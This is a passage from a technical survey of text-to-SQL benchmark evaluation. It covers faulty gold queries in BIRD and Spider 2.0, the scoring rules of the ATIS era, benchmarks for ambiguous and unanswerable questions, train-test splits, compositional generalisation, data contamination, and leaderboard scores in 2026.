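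The systems' individual ranks are not reliable. With 100 items, each score has a standard error of four to five percentage points, so many neighbouring systems could swap places on another sample. With only 16 systems, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. The systems' outputs probably vary between runs as well. The corrected items account for a 22-point rise in CHESS's score, so its score on the untouched items must have fallen by three points.

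CHESS's rise is too large to dismiss as chance, but it has two causes. On 12 items, the researchers changed only the gold query, and CHESS went from wrong to right. For 11 of these, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected gold query, so the faulty gold queries had lowered its score by about 11 points. Another 14 gains came from items where the researchers had also rewritten the question or the note. Some of those items may have become easier, because a clearer question removes the need to guess.

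The ranking also depends on how much the researchers correct. When they repaired the gold queries by hand but left the questions and notes unchanged, the resulting ranking correlated at only 0.59 with the ranking from the full correction. Changing the data mattered much less, since the rankings with and without the data changes correlated at 0.95. Systems therefore differ in how well they handle unclear questions as well as in how well they write SQL, and an evaluator has to decide which to measure.

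For that reason, Jin and colleagues published two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev, which build on Arcwise's work. Arcwise-Plat-SQL corrects the gold queries but leaves the questions and notes unchanged. Arcwise-Plat also removes the ambiguities.

Zhou and colleagues calculated how much correcting faulty items could change the gap between two systems. Each correction can change it by at most two marks. If n of the N items are faulty, and the corrections are independent and favour neither system on average, the standard deviation of the total change is at most 2√n/N. With 564 faulty items out of 1,534, that is 3.1 percentage points, so a lead has to exceed about 5.1 points to be significant at the 95% level. On BIRD's development set, the top system leads each of the next 20 by less than this.

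They call the threshold conservative because it assumes the largest possible change for every faulty item. But it also assumes that corrections favour no system on average, and the results for CHESS and OpenSearch-SQL cast doubt on that. If the faults consistently penalise one system's style, a lead of more than five points could disappear too.

BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set, which outsiders cannot audit. Zhou and colleagues found that the order of the top 30 systems on the test set is closer to their order on the development set than their model of the errors predicts. Similar errors in both sets would explain this, because they would favor the same systems in both rankings. Another possible explanation is that the model overstates the uncertainty.

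### How the benchmarks' makers responded

BIRD's makers have asked users to report gold errors since June 2023. According to the project's page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, they checked every development item that September and fixed all the errors they found, which raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15%. They released Mini-Dev in June 2024 as a set of "high-quality examples" and updated it in July 2025 after user comments. Arcwise audited the first version of Mini-Dev, as did Jin and colleagues.

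The largest revision came in November 2025, when five PhD researchers led a review of the whole development set with help from engineers and master's students. The BIRD team thanks Arcwise, among others, for suggestions. Jin and colleagues' paper appeared two months later, so the revision responds to earlier critics and not to the 52.8% figure.

The revision seems to have removed few of the errors. Zhou and colleagues compared it with an earlier version and found that BIRD's makers had changed 475 of the 1,534 gold queries (31%). They had also changed 21 of the 68 faulty items in the study's random sample (31%). As far as a sample of that size can show, they were no more likely to change a faulty item than a sound one. The estimated share of faulty items fell only from 39% to 37%, well within the margin of error.

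Jin and colleagues audited the 20 August version of Spider 2.0's gold queries. The queries were revised on 29 October 2025, so the current rate may be lower than the 62.8% they found.

BIRD's makers partly disagree with the auditors about ambiguity. They reworded questions to reduce it, but they regard some ambiguity as inherent in natural language and a realistic part of the task. They plan to add a leaderboard setting in which a system can ask the user what a question means.

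## Questions with several right answers, or none

The dispute over ambiguity between BIRD's makers and its auditors concerns the first condition for trusting a match, which is that the question has one meaning. The ATIS evaluators faced the same problem in 1990, long before BIRD, and most modern remedies resemble something they tried.

### Four ways to lack a single answer

Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, define the problem by counting queries. Let f(q, D, K) be the set of non-equivalent queries that correctly answer question q on database D, given external knowledge K. The question is ambiguous if this set has two or more members and unanswerable if it is empty. That covers at least four different problems on the drivers database:

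| Problem | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | How many drivers scored more than 10 points? | 3 in a single race; 4 over the season, once the table includes Imola |
| Ambiguous column | Which team is Ana in? (if `results` also had a `team` column for the team on the day) | the team in `drivers` or the one in `results` |
| Unspecified output | Which drivers scored more than 10 points? | ids, names or both |
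| Nothing to find | Who is the youngest driver? | none, because there are no dates of birth |

Each problem has a different remedy. When the wording is ambiguous, only the user knows which meaning was intended. Documentation can often show which column to use. A lenient comparator can accept several output formats, and BIRD-Interact, a benchmark in which systems can ask questions, lists row order and row limits separately as "non-critical" ambiguities. When the database cannot answer a question, the best reply explains what is missing.

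Whether a question counts as ambiguous or unanswerable depends on what the user is assumed to know. Sullutrone and colleagues call a request for grades "in alphabetic notation" unanswerable if nothing explains how numbers map to letters. BIRD-Interact deliberately deletes such definitions, and the system is supposed to ask the user for them.

### How ATIS compared answers

The ATIS laboratories had built very different systems and had no agreed way to write down what a sentence meant. According to Hirschman, Bates and colleagues, in *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding*, the laboratories thought it far easier to compare answers from the database. Each system wrote its answer in the Common Answer Specification, a small notation for a yes or no, a number, a piece of text, or a table given as a list of rows.

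Boisen and Bates, in *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, describe how the comparator handled tables:

1. It chose columns in the system's table to stand for the columns of the reference answer.
2. It dropped the other columns, and then any duplicate rows.
3. It checked whether the two tables had the same set of rows.
4. If not, it tried another choice of columns.

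Suppose the question is "Which teams have a driver with more than 10 points?" and the reference answer is `(("Red") ("Blue"))`. A system replies `(("Ana" "Red") ("Bo" "Red") ("Cy" "Blue"))`. The comparator accepts this reply because the team column matches the reference once the duplicate "Red" is removed, even though the name column doesn't match. The comparator also ignores row order and allows decimals to differ by 0.01%.

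The evaluators chose this leniency deliberately. If the question is when the earliest flight leaves, one system might return only a time and another might add the airline and flight number. Dictating the exact columns would have required many more agreements and more changes to each system.

### Which questions ATIS scored

The first test, in June 1990, used only what the evaluators called class A questions. According to Bates, Boisen and Makhoul's *Developing an Evaluation Methodology for Spoken Language Systems*, this class excluded questions that depended on an earlier one, vague or ambiguous questions, badly garbled questions, questions the database could not answer, and attempts to break the system. These exclusions made the marking reliable but removed about half of what people had said.

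The evaluators then readmitted questions as they found ways to score them. For February 1991 they admitted "testably ambiguous" questions, for which they could list the acceptable answers. Pallett (1991), in *Session 2*, also reports a trial of 38 question pairs in which the second question depended on the first. In February 1992 the evaluators scored all context-dependent questions, known as class D, within complete sessions. The remainder, class X, stayed unscored.

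The evaluators also stopped telling the laboratories which class a question belonged to. Until then, the laboratories had known in advance that every class A question was answerable and made sense on its own, information that a system in real use would not have. But a system still gained nothing by recognising a class X question, because the evaluators ignored its reply.

### The Principles of Interpretation

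Even a class A question could mean different things to different laboratories. A "direct" flight from Boston to Dallas might or might not stop in Chicago on the way. The participants settled such points in their shared document, the Principles of Interpretation, which had about 60 entries by November 1991. Some of them were:

- "Morning" runs from 0000 to 1200, with both end points excluded. A flight at exactly noon is therefore not a morning flight, although a wizard's query in an earlier session had included one.
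- A city is "near" an airport if the airport serves it.
- A time before 13:00 without "a.m." or "p.m." can mean either.
- A question that needs arithmetic has no interpretation, unless it only needs counting, comparing, or finding a maximum or minimum.

The participants changed their minds about some points. In 1990 a flight's "stops" included its destination, but by late 1991 the term covered only intermediate stops.

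Where two readings were both reasonable, the annotators kept both and joined the answers with `OR`. In that notation, the gold answer to "How many drivers scored more than 10 points?" would be `(3 OR 4)`, and the comparator would accept either number. (The ban on arithmetic would in fact have ruled out the season reading, which needs a sum.)

The Principles also contain a strict test for ambiguity. A question is ambiguous if its readings need different SQL, even when both queries return the same answer on the current data. By this test, the question about 10 points is ambiguous even when Monaco is the only race. *ABISS* instead keeps an ambiguous question only if its two readings return different results, so it would discard this one until the data also included Imola. The *ABISS* rule suits a test of whether a system found the right reading, because matching results would not show which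 reading the system chose. The ATIS rule depends only on the question's possible readings, so a question labeled ambiguous remains so when the data change.

By early 1993 the document was about ten pages long and covered decisions on some 10,000 utterances. Hirschman and colleagues found it remarkable that so little text was enough, and new issues were arising more slowly. *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results*, by Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues, provides some independent evidence that the document worked. Laboratories could challenge the marking of the test, and the adjudicators made changes to 125 utterances, or 12.9% of the set. Only 20 of these changes came from disagreements about the Principles or the use of context. Most of the others corrected software faults, annotation slips and transcription errors. However, 20 is probably an undercount, because laboratories had little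 reason to challenge marks in their own favour.

The answerable share of the test set rose from 67% in 1992 to 80% in 1993. In *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1994) suggest that extending the Principles was one reason. They also suspect that the newly admitted questions were harder. With typed input, the lowest error rate on context-dependent questions rose from 6.4% to 13.8%, even though developers had had another year to improve the systems.

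### How much a system could return

Ignoring extra columns had an obvious weakness. A system could reply to every question about a flight with everything it knew:

```lisp
(("AA" 152 0920 1015 "BOS" "CHI" "SNACK"))
```

That row is a correct answer whether the user asks when American flight 152 leaves, which flight is the earliest from Boston to Chicago, or whether the 9:20 flight serves a meal. The system only has to identify the flight, not understand what the user wanted to know about it. Bates and colleagues pointed this out in 1990, and participants at the February 1991 meeting worried that some laboratories were exploiting it.

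Two researchers at SRI proposed a remedy, which the evaluators adopted for the February 1992 test. Each question now had a minimum answer, containing the data a correct reply had to include, and a maximum answer, containing everything it could reasonably include. A reply that went beyond the maximum was wrong. A program derived the maximum from the minimum, so annotators had no extra work. For a question about a flight's arrival time, the minimum was the flight's id and the time, and the maximum also allowed the airline and flight number, but not the meals or fares.

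Many current comparators apply only half of this rule. The script for the SQL versions of Spider 2.0 ignores extra columns, as ATIS did before 1992, while BIRD's script rejects any answer that contains them. Neither script distinguishes a helpful extra column from columns added to cover every possibility.

### The price of a wrong answer

A system could also reply `NO_ANSWER`. In June 1990 the evaluators counted right, wrong and missing answers separately, and left open how harshly to judge a wrong one. That November, Pallett reports, a committee decided on "intuitive grounds" that a wrong answer was twice as bad as none. If R, W and N are the percentages of right, wrong and missing answers, then

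weighted error = 2W + N

score = 100 − (2W + N) = R − W,

where the last step uses R + W + N = 100. A system that got everything wrong scored −100.

The weight determines when guessing pays. Suppose a system's answer has probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs w times as much as a missing one. Answering has an expected cost of w(1 − p) and declining has a cost of 1, so the system should answer only if

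p > 1 − 1/w.

With w = 2, a system should answer if it is more than 50% sure. A later experiment with one system suggested that this was too cautious. Users noticed 90% of errors before their next question, and only the other 10% took up several turns. Hirschman and colleagues report that this reduced the estimated weight to 1.25, which puts the threshold at 20%.

The programme manager at ARPA, as DARPA was then called, reconsidered the double penalty, and the 1993 tests counted wrong and missing answers equally. Pallett and colleagues report the decision without giving a reason, but the user experiment also supported equal penalties. With w = 1 the threshold is zero, so a system loses nothing by guessing. Most laboratories changed their strategy, and their systems rarely used `NO_ANSWER` after that.

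The evaluators never found an automatic way to give a system credit for asking the user a question. The comparator accepted only answers from the database, so it marked every request for clarification as wrong. In October 1992 they tried having people review complete conversations, which let reviewers judge a system's question appropriate. Any two reviewers agreed about 90% of the time, but differences between users and between travel scenarios made the results hard to compare. By 1994 the evaluators were no longer actively developing the method, according to *Expanding the Scope of the ATIS Task* by Dahl, Bates and colleagues.

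### Notes that choose a reading

BIRD's leaderboard records the use of the benchmark's external-knowledge notes under the heading "Oracle Knowledge". The name is fair because annotators recorded these notes alongside the gold queries.

The ATIS Principles also fixed meanings in advance, but as general rules. The evaluators froze them several months before a test, and a developer who had read the rule for "morning" could apply it to any question. A BIRD note applies to one item and doesn't help a system answer the next user's question. A company that wanted reliable answers from its own database would do better to write something like the Principles.

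Corrections to the benchmark can also leave an ambiguity in place. *MCI-SQL* rewrote questions, notes and gold queries, but kept the original gold query whenever the annotators' version returned the same result, even if their version was more reasonable. A gold query based on the wrong reading of a question therefore survives if it returns the same result as the corrected query on the benchmark's data.

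### Several accepted queries

ATIS gave full credit for any one of the acceptable answers. Two later benchmarks test whether a system can produce all the readings of a question.

Bhaskar and colleagues introduced AmbiQT in 2023, with more than 3,000 questions that have two gold queries each. They adapted Spider's databases so that each question fits two queries. For example, they might give a table two columns whose names are both synonyms of the word in the question, or add a table of totals that a query could also compute from the other tables. A system returns several candidate queries, and the main test is whether both gold queries are among them. On the drivers database, a system that offered five variations of the single-race query would fail.

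For AMBROSIA (2024), Saparina and Lapata had people write ambiguous questions for specially generated databases, along with a clear rewording of each reading. The questions have three kinds of ambiguity. In scope ambiguity, a word like "every" can apply to each item separately or to all of them together. In attachment ambiguity, a phrase can modify one noun or two. ABISS has the example "professors and students in engineering", where the professors may or may not be in engineering. The third kind is vagueness, where a general term could refer to several things in the database.

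In both benchmarks, a program can still mark the answers by comparing each candidate query with each gold query. But a list of queries only helps users who can choose between them, and most users of these systems cannot read SQL.

### Credit for declining

EHRSQL (2022) scores systems on unanswerable questions, which ATIS left unscored. It uses questions collected from 222 hospital staff, including doctors and nurses, and keeps some that cannot be answered from the patient databases. A system that writes a query for one of these loses precision, the share of its answers that are right.

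The makers of TrustSQL (2024) use an explicit penalty c:

| | System answers correctly | System answers wrongly | System declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | −c | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | – | −c | 1 |

On answerable questions, setting the penalty for a wrong answer, c, to 1 gives the old ATIS score, R − W (right answers minus wrong ones). A system that knows a question is answerable should reply if its probability of being right, p, is greater than c/(1 + c), so with c = 10 it needs to be about 91% sure. TrustSQL also gives 1 point for declining an unanswerable question, which ATIS never did.

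No single penalty c suits every use. A wrong dose in a hospital report may do far more harm than a missing one, while the ATIS users mostly noticed a wrong flight and asked again. Reporting scores at several penalties lets readers choose the one that fits their use and exposes systems that rank highly only because they guess. However, declining to answer an ambiguous question is a poor response if the user could have clarified it in a few words.

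### Asking a simulated user

*BIRD-INTERACT* (ICLR 2026) replaces the people in the 1992 experiment with a language model that plays the user. Twelve annotators took clear tasks from LiveSQLBench and made them ambiguous by blurring the wording or removing entries from a knowledge base. They paired each ambiguity with the part of the gold query that resolves it.

In one task, a museum wants to know which artefacts "need urgent care". The user means a ranking by the Artifact Vulnerability Score, but the score's definition is missing from the knowledge base. The system has to ask what "urgent" means and then how to calculate the score. If its SQL passes the tests, the user makes a follow-up request.

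A simulated user that can see the gold query may reveal it, so the benchmark splits the simulator's work into two steps. A model first sorts the system's question into one of three types: about a listed ambiguity, about some other reasonable detail, or improper, such as a request for the solution. It then writes a reply suited to that type. On a test set of 2,100 questions, ordinary simulators mishandled up to 67.4% of the improper ones, while the best two-step version mishandled 2.7%. Across seven models, success rates with one version of the two-step simulator correlated at 0.84 with success rates with human users, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary version. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only seven models.

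The benchmark has two modes. In the guided mode, the system can ask as many questions as there are ambiguities, plus three, and then submits its SQL. In the agentic mode, it decides for itself when to explore the database, ask or submit, and each action uses up part of a budget. These are the success rates of five of the seven models on the full set of 600 tasks:

| Model | Guided: first request | Guided: both requests | Agentic: first request | Agentic: both requests |
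|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| o3-mini | 24.0% | 15.8% | 19.8% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 22.0% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 4.2% |

GPT-5 ranked last of the seven models in the guided mode and first in the agentic mode. Its guided score improved significantly when the researchers gave it the clarifications that two other models had obtained, so difficulty in asking for clarification accounted for much of its low score.

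These models date from 2025. The newest results, from October 2026, are for Claude Opus 4.8. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) first gave the model every clarification and kept only the tasks it then solved, which were 171 of 300 in the smaller version of the benchmark and 225 of 600 in the full one. When the model had to ask for the clarifications itself, it solved 74.3% of the 171 tasks and 67.1% of the 225. Without asking, it solved 22.8% of the 171.

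These figures look far better than GPT-5's, but they leave out the tasks that the model failed even with full information. The 67.1% amounts to about 151 tasks, or 25% of the original 600. The filter also shows that difficult SQL, as well as ambiguity, contributes a lot to low scores on BIRD-Interact. For comparison, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports 80.04% on the original BIRD, where a system can't ask a user questions.

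Li and colleagues also checked whether Opus 4.8 had asked about every listed ambiguity. On the smaller set, it both asked about all of them and got the right answer in only 33.9% of the tasks. In another 40.4%, it got the right answer without asking about all of them, so more than half of its successes involved an assumption. Some of these assumptions may have been sound inferences from the data, because the measure counts only questions to the user, but an assumption that is right for one user could be wrong for another.

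Telling the model to ask more questions raised its accuracy from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten, but by then nearly half of the questions were about unimportant details or things the user couldn't answer. The researchers' method, PlanPool, makes the model list its questions and either ask or explicitly drop each one before it submits. With PlanPool, the model solved 49.1% of tasks with every ambiguity covered, up from 33.9%, and asked an average of 4.2 questions. On the full set, the model made fewer assumptions with PlanPool but its accuracy stayed at 67.1%, so a benchmark that marked only the final result would have shown no benefit.

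### A defect to remove or an ability to measure

The case for removing ambiguity is strongest when each question has one gold query and the system cannot ask for clarification. Its score then depends on guessing which reading the annotator chose, and a good guess is hard to distinguish from a shared habit. In *ABISS*, Sullutrone and colleagues tested ten models on questions with two readings. Where at least five of the models leaned towards one reading, 94.0% of those models leaned the same way. An ambiguous question can therefore go unnoticed if the annotator shares the models' habit, and nearly every system fails it if the annotator does not. Clear questions also let evaluators tell a misunderstanding from a mistake in the SQL. ATIS showed that a community can agree on the meaning of most vague terms in advance, at least for one subject.

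On the other side, users will keep asking unclear questions, and a benchmark without them misses what may be the largest source of error. The *ABISS* models classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable, and in those cases they asked for clarification only 15% of the time. When the researchers told them what kind of ambiguity each question had, they asked in 80% of the same cases. The next table gives average accuracy on the ambiguous questions when the models had that information:

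| Condition | BIRD databases | Spider databases |
|---|---|---|
| The model must answer at once | 20.3% | 24.8% |
| The model may ask | 64.6% | 78.9% |
| The model gets the clarification in advance | 72.4% | 84.6% |

Once a model had received a relevant reply, its accuracy was within three points of its accuracy when given the clarification in advance. Most of the remaining loss came from conversations in which the model never asked for clarification, a failure that a benchmark cannot detect if it supplies the clarification itself.

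Ambiguity therefore adds noise and should be removed when an item has one gold query and gives the system no way to ask for clarification. It is a fair test when the benchmark's makers have recorded the possible readings and the system can ask which one the user means. The benchmark also needs clear questions, because otherwise a system could do well by always asking. Every BIRD-Interact task is ambiguous, so that benchmark cannot measure whether a system asks only when it needs to. *ABISS* mixes clear, ambiguous and unanswerable questions, and it pairs each ambiguous question with two simulated users who intend different readings. A system that always guesses the same reading satisfies only one of them.

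The drawback is that evaluation again depends on the judgement of language models. In *ABISS*, models wrote the questions and gold queries, played the users and judged the explanations for unanswerable questions. Two experts checked a sample of 130 questions and found 83.1% of the gold queries correct and both readings natural for 84.3% of the ambiguous questions.

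## What a high score shows about ability

Even if every answer is graded correctly, a high score shows only that a system did well on the items in the test. The last of the five conditions for trusting a match is that this success extends to new items. Whether a score is evidence of that depends on how much the test items differ from the ones the system learned from.

### Splitting by question, by query or by database

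Suppose a training set includes "How many drivers scored more than 10 points?" and its gold query. Benchmark makers can keep the test items separate from it in three ways, which *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* sets out:

| Split | What the training set may not contain | A test item this allows |
|---|---|---|
| By question | the same pair of question and query | "Count the drivers with over 15 points" |
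| By query | the same query with other values | "Which team has the most points?" |
| By database | any question about the racing database | "How many patients made more than 3 visits?" |

Splitting training and test data by question tests whether a system can handle new wording, while splitting by query tests whether it can write new queries for a schema it knows. Spider introduced the split by database, which tests whether a system can use an unfamiliar schema. But a system may still succeed by reusing query patterns from training, since a question about patients in one database can need almost the same SQL as a question about drivers in another.

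In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built a deliberately limited system to test how much ability a split by question requires. The system collects templates from the training queries by replacing values such as 10 with slots. For each test question, a small neural network chooses a template and picks the words that fill its slots. The system cannot produce a query whose template is missing from the training set, so it scores zero on a split by query.

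The researchers compared it with ordinary neural networks that write a query piece by piece. The table gives the results for one that can also copy words from the question:

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template system, split by question | Neural network, split by question | Neural network, split by query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| ATIS | 5.6 | 46% | 51% | 32% |
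| Scholar | 4.2 | 52% | 59% | 5% |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 57% | 71% | 20% |
| Academic | 1.1 | 0% | 81% | 74% |

The template system beat the neural network on Advising, a set of questions about university courses that repeats each query more often than the other datasets do. When the researchers split Advising by query, 675 of the 705 queries the network wrote were copies of other queries in the dataset with only the names changed, so it had learned to recognise questions rather than to write SQL.

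Academic has almost one query per question, so its two splits are nearly the same. Yelp and IMDB also repeat few queries, but the network scored only 4% and 9% on them when they were split by query, so low repetition doesn't guarantee a good score on new queries. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that Academic is easy because all its questions start with "return me" and follow a simple pattern.

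The size of the drop also depends on the notation used for the queries. When the researchers repeated the test on ATIS and GeoQuery with a logical notation instead of SQL, the choice of split made little difference. The logical notation stays closer to the wording of the question, and they think this encourages a model to learn how the parts fit together.

What counts as the same query also matters. `SELECT name FROM drivers WHERE team = 'Red'` and `SELECT race FROM results WHERE points = 25` use different tables and columns but have the same form. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) hides table and column names as well as values before it splits the data, so both queries have to go on the same side of the split. WikiSQL has 77,840 distinct queries if only the values are hidden, but 488 forms if the names are hidden too, and a single form covers more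 than half of the dataset. ATIS has 751 forms, though it is about a fifteenth of WikiSQL's size.

Early systems also struggled with splits by database. Dave and colleagues describe UNITE, which combines 18 public datasets and keeps the overlap between training and test schemas small. None of the models its makers tested, including OpenAI's early Codex, got more than about half of the questions right on unfamiliar databases.

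### New combinations of familiar parts

A new query can be hard because it contains an unfamiliar part or because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset designed to isolate the second difficulty. For example, a system might be trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then tested on "Who produced Inception?", every part of which appeared in training, but not in that combination.

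Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions about Freebase. A program built each question and its query from a set of 443 rules and recorded which rules it used. The researchers call the rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. They then measured how much a training set and a test set differ. If pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set, the divergence is

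D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α).

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical in the training and test sets and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats both sets alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training at all matters much more than how often. Suppose two compounds each make up half of the test set. The divergence is 0.04 if one makes up 90% of the training set and the other 10%, but 0.46 if the training set contains only one of them.

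A search program moved examples between the two sets to make the compound divergence as large as possible, about 0.7, while the atom divergence stayed at or below 0.02. The networks had about 96,000 training examples either way:

| Network | Random split | Maximum compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% |

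The most common error was to leave out part of the question. For "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name, the best network's output left out "female". Accuracy correlated strongly with compound divergence (R² between 0.81 and 0.88) and much less with whether the test questions were longer than the training ones (0.11 to 0.22). Keysers and colleagues also split CFQ by query form, but the compound divergence was just 0.008, which shows that training and test sets with different query forms can still share many of the same combinations.

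*-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also fell as compound divergence rose in networks designed to recombine familiar parts. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends the method to datasets that were not generated by a program. It treats pieces of the query, such as `longest` and `river`, as atoms and combinations of them, such as `longest(river)`, as compounds.

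These drops came from fairly small networks trained only on the dataset's own examples. In 2022 Andrew Drozdov and colleagues averaged 95% on the same three CFQ splits by prompting a version of Codex, using about 1% of the training examples. Their method breaks a question into parts and shows the model worked examples of each part. Language models are therefore not inherently unable to recombine known parts. But this result is harder to interpret than the earlier ones, because Keysers and colleagues controlled everything their networks had seen, while nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in Codex's training data.

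### Spider in a model's training data

Leakage, or data contamination, means that a model's training data included the test. Spider's development set has been on the web since 2018, so any later model's training data may include it.

Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of contamination in GPT-3.5. They wrote a new benchmark, Termite, with 202 questions over ten handmade databases, and matched it to Spider in number of tables, column-name style and query difficulty. They distribute Termite encrypted, with the key, so that web crawlers don't collect it by accident.

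The researchers first hid a quarter of the column names in each database and asked GPT-3.5 to fill them in. It restored 33% of the hidden names in Spider's databases and 13% in Termite's, and for two Spider databases it got every name right. They then had it write queries and scored these with test suites. They also tested it with the foreign keys and sample rows removed from each database's description, reasoning that this would lower accuracy less if the model had memorized the database.

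| Difficulty | Spider | Termite | Spider, keys and rows removed | Termite, keys and rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 74% | 91% | 62% |
| Medium | 77% | 67% | 73% | 64% |
| Hard | 49% | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Extra hard | 31% | 31% | 29% | 29% |

Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that contamination inflated GPT-3.5's score on Spider, but their results fit this explanation only loosely. Scores varied so much between databases that the gaps on easy and hard questions are barely larger than chance would produce, and the gap on medium questions is within the range of chance. There was no gap on the extra hard questions, where a memorised gold query would help most, so the model may have remembered Spider's schemas rather than its answers.

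Termite could also be harder than Spider. Ten people who knew SQL did about equally well on both sets, averaging 91% on Spider and 94% on Termite. But they only had to pick the right query out of three, which is a weak test of how hard the queries are to write.

Changing the items is another way to look for memorised answers. Dr.Spider, which Shuaichen Chang and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 17 sets of Spider items with changes to the databases, the wording or the queries. Even the most robust model they tested scored 14% lower overall. *SQLMorph* (2026) generates altered items automatically, and heavy abbreviation reduced accuracy by up to 17% in its tests.

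A lower score on altered items has at least two possible causes. Renaming `points` to `pts_awd` removes the advantage of a model that had memorised the original, but it also makes the item harder for a model that had never seen the database. Whatever the cause, a user whose own columns have such names should expect a lower score than the published one. To show leakage, a researcher would need alterations that leave the difficulty unchanged, such as replacing one clear name with another.

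### Published answers and hidden tests

Lei and colleagues announced on 24 December 2024 that they would release all of Spider 2.0's examples and gold answers so that teams could evaluate their own systems. They would release only a few of the gold queries. Two weeks later they advised against fine-tuning on those queries, which were meant to help people design prompts. In April 2025 they also published the list of tables that each task needs, and required teams that used it to say so. *HybridResearcher* (2026) uses the released gold answers to grade the 135 SQLite tasks, because only 24 of them come with a gold query.

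Public answers let a team test a change in an afternoon instead of waiting for the organisers, but they also let a system improve on the benchmark without becoming better at the task. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and reports the best one. If their results on the 547 tasks vary independently, the reported score will be about four points too high on average. The bias is smaller if the versions tend to fail the same tasks. A team can gain more by reading the failures, working out what the gold answers required and adding rules to the prompt, but some of those rules will be no use to anyone else.

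BIRD keeps its test set hidden, so teams send their systems to the organisers for scoring. A copy of BIRD's leaderboard that ends in July 2024 lists scores on both the public development set and the hidden test set. Nearly all the systems that used the external-knowledge notes and have both scores did better on the hidden set. The leader, Distillery, scored 67.2% on the development set and 71.8% on the test set. If these systems had mainly memorised the public items, they would more likely have done better on the development set, although the hidden questions may just be easier.

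Keeping a test secret also has drawbacks. Auditors can't check hidden gold queries for faults, and Ranaldi and colleagues point out that a hidden test may not be new to a model if its databases came from public sites such as Kaggle. The remaining option is to keep writing new items, as the LiveSQLBench team does, but this takes more expert time and makes scores hard to compare between releases.

### Scores in 2026

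In the paper that introduced Spider 2.0, Lei and colleagues reported that an agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the new benchmark's tasks, compared with 91.2% on Spider and 73.0% on BIRD. The gap suggested that the older benchmarks had become too easy to show whether a model could do the work companies needed.

The methods that did well on BIRD in 2023 and 2024 confirm it. The Spider 2.0 team also ran four of them on Spider 2.0-Snow, three with GPT-4o and the fourth, CodeS, with its own fine-tuned model:

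| Method | BIRD, hidden test set | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 66.7% | 1.3% |
| CodeS-15B | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| DAIL-SQL | 57.4% | 2.2% |
| DIN-SQL | 55.9% | 0.0% |

The methods could have had some skill at writing SQL and still scored this low, because their developers had built them for SQLite and for schemas with dozens of columns, whereas Snow uses Snowflake's dialect and averages over 800 columns per database. A method can fail every task because the schema doesn't fit in the prompt. But a company that had chosen one of these methods for its warehouse because of its BIRD score would have gotten poor results.

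Since then, scores on both benchmarks have risen. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result on BIRD rose from just below 72% in July 2024 to 82% by August 2026. Dave and colleagues give the highest published test result as 81.67%, for Agentar-Scale-SQL. General models score lower without such a system around them. The Decoder reports about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

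Scores on Snow rose much more steeply. In a May 2026 copy of the leaderboard, Native mini leads with 90.31%, ahead of a system from AT&T and RelationalAI at 86.28%. The original o1-preview agent scores 23.58% on the same leaderboard. That is a better baseline for measuring progress than the 21.3% from the full 632-task benchmark, a setting the makers withdrew in May 2025.

BIRD may have little room left for progress. Alrashed and colleagues used their verification methods to audit Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, KaggleDBQA, and found that more than two thirds of a strong system's apparent failures came from flawed labels. Once a system has fixed its real errors, it can raise its score mainly by guessing what the annotators did. The benchmarks are also far simpler than some workplace databases. Zhu and colleagues note that a large company's data systems can have millions of columns.

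### What the human figure on BIRD measures

BIRD's leaderboard lists "Human Performance" first, at 92.96%. Google Cloud treats this figure as the level near which further gains become harder, in a post on its own results. The best-supported audits of the development set suggest that more than a third of the gold queries have faults. If so, it is odd that people could match 93% of them.

The human score of 92.96% comes from the benchmark's own query writers, who helped write the answer key and were scored on their first attempts. Suppose the gold query was always one of the two writers' first attempts. Whenever they disagreed, one would match it and the other would not. If they disagreed on a share x of the items, their average score would be 1 − x/2, and 92.96% would mean that they disagreed on about 14%. (If experts sometimes chose a third query, x would be smaller.) On this account, the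 score mostly measures how often two people with the same notes and documentation write queries that return the same result.

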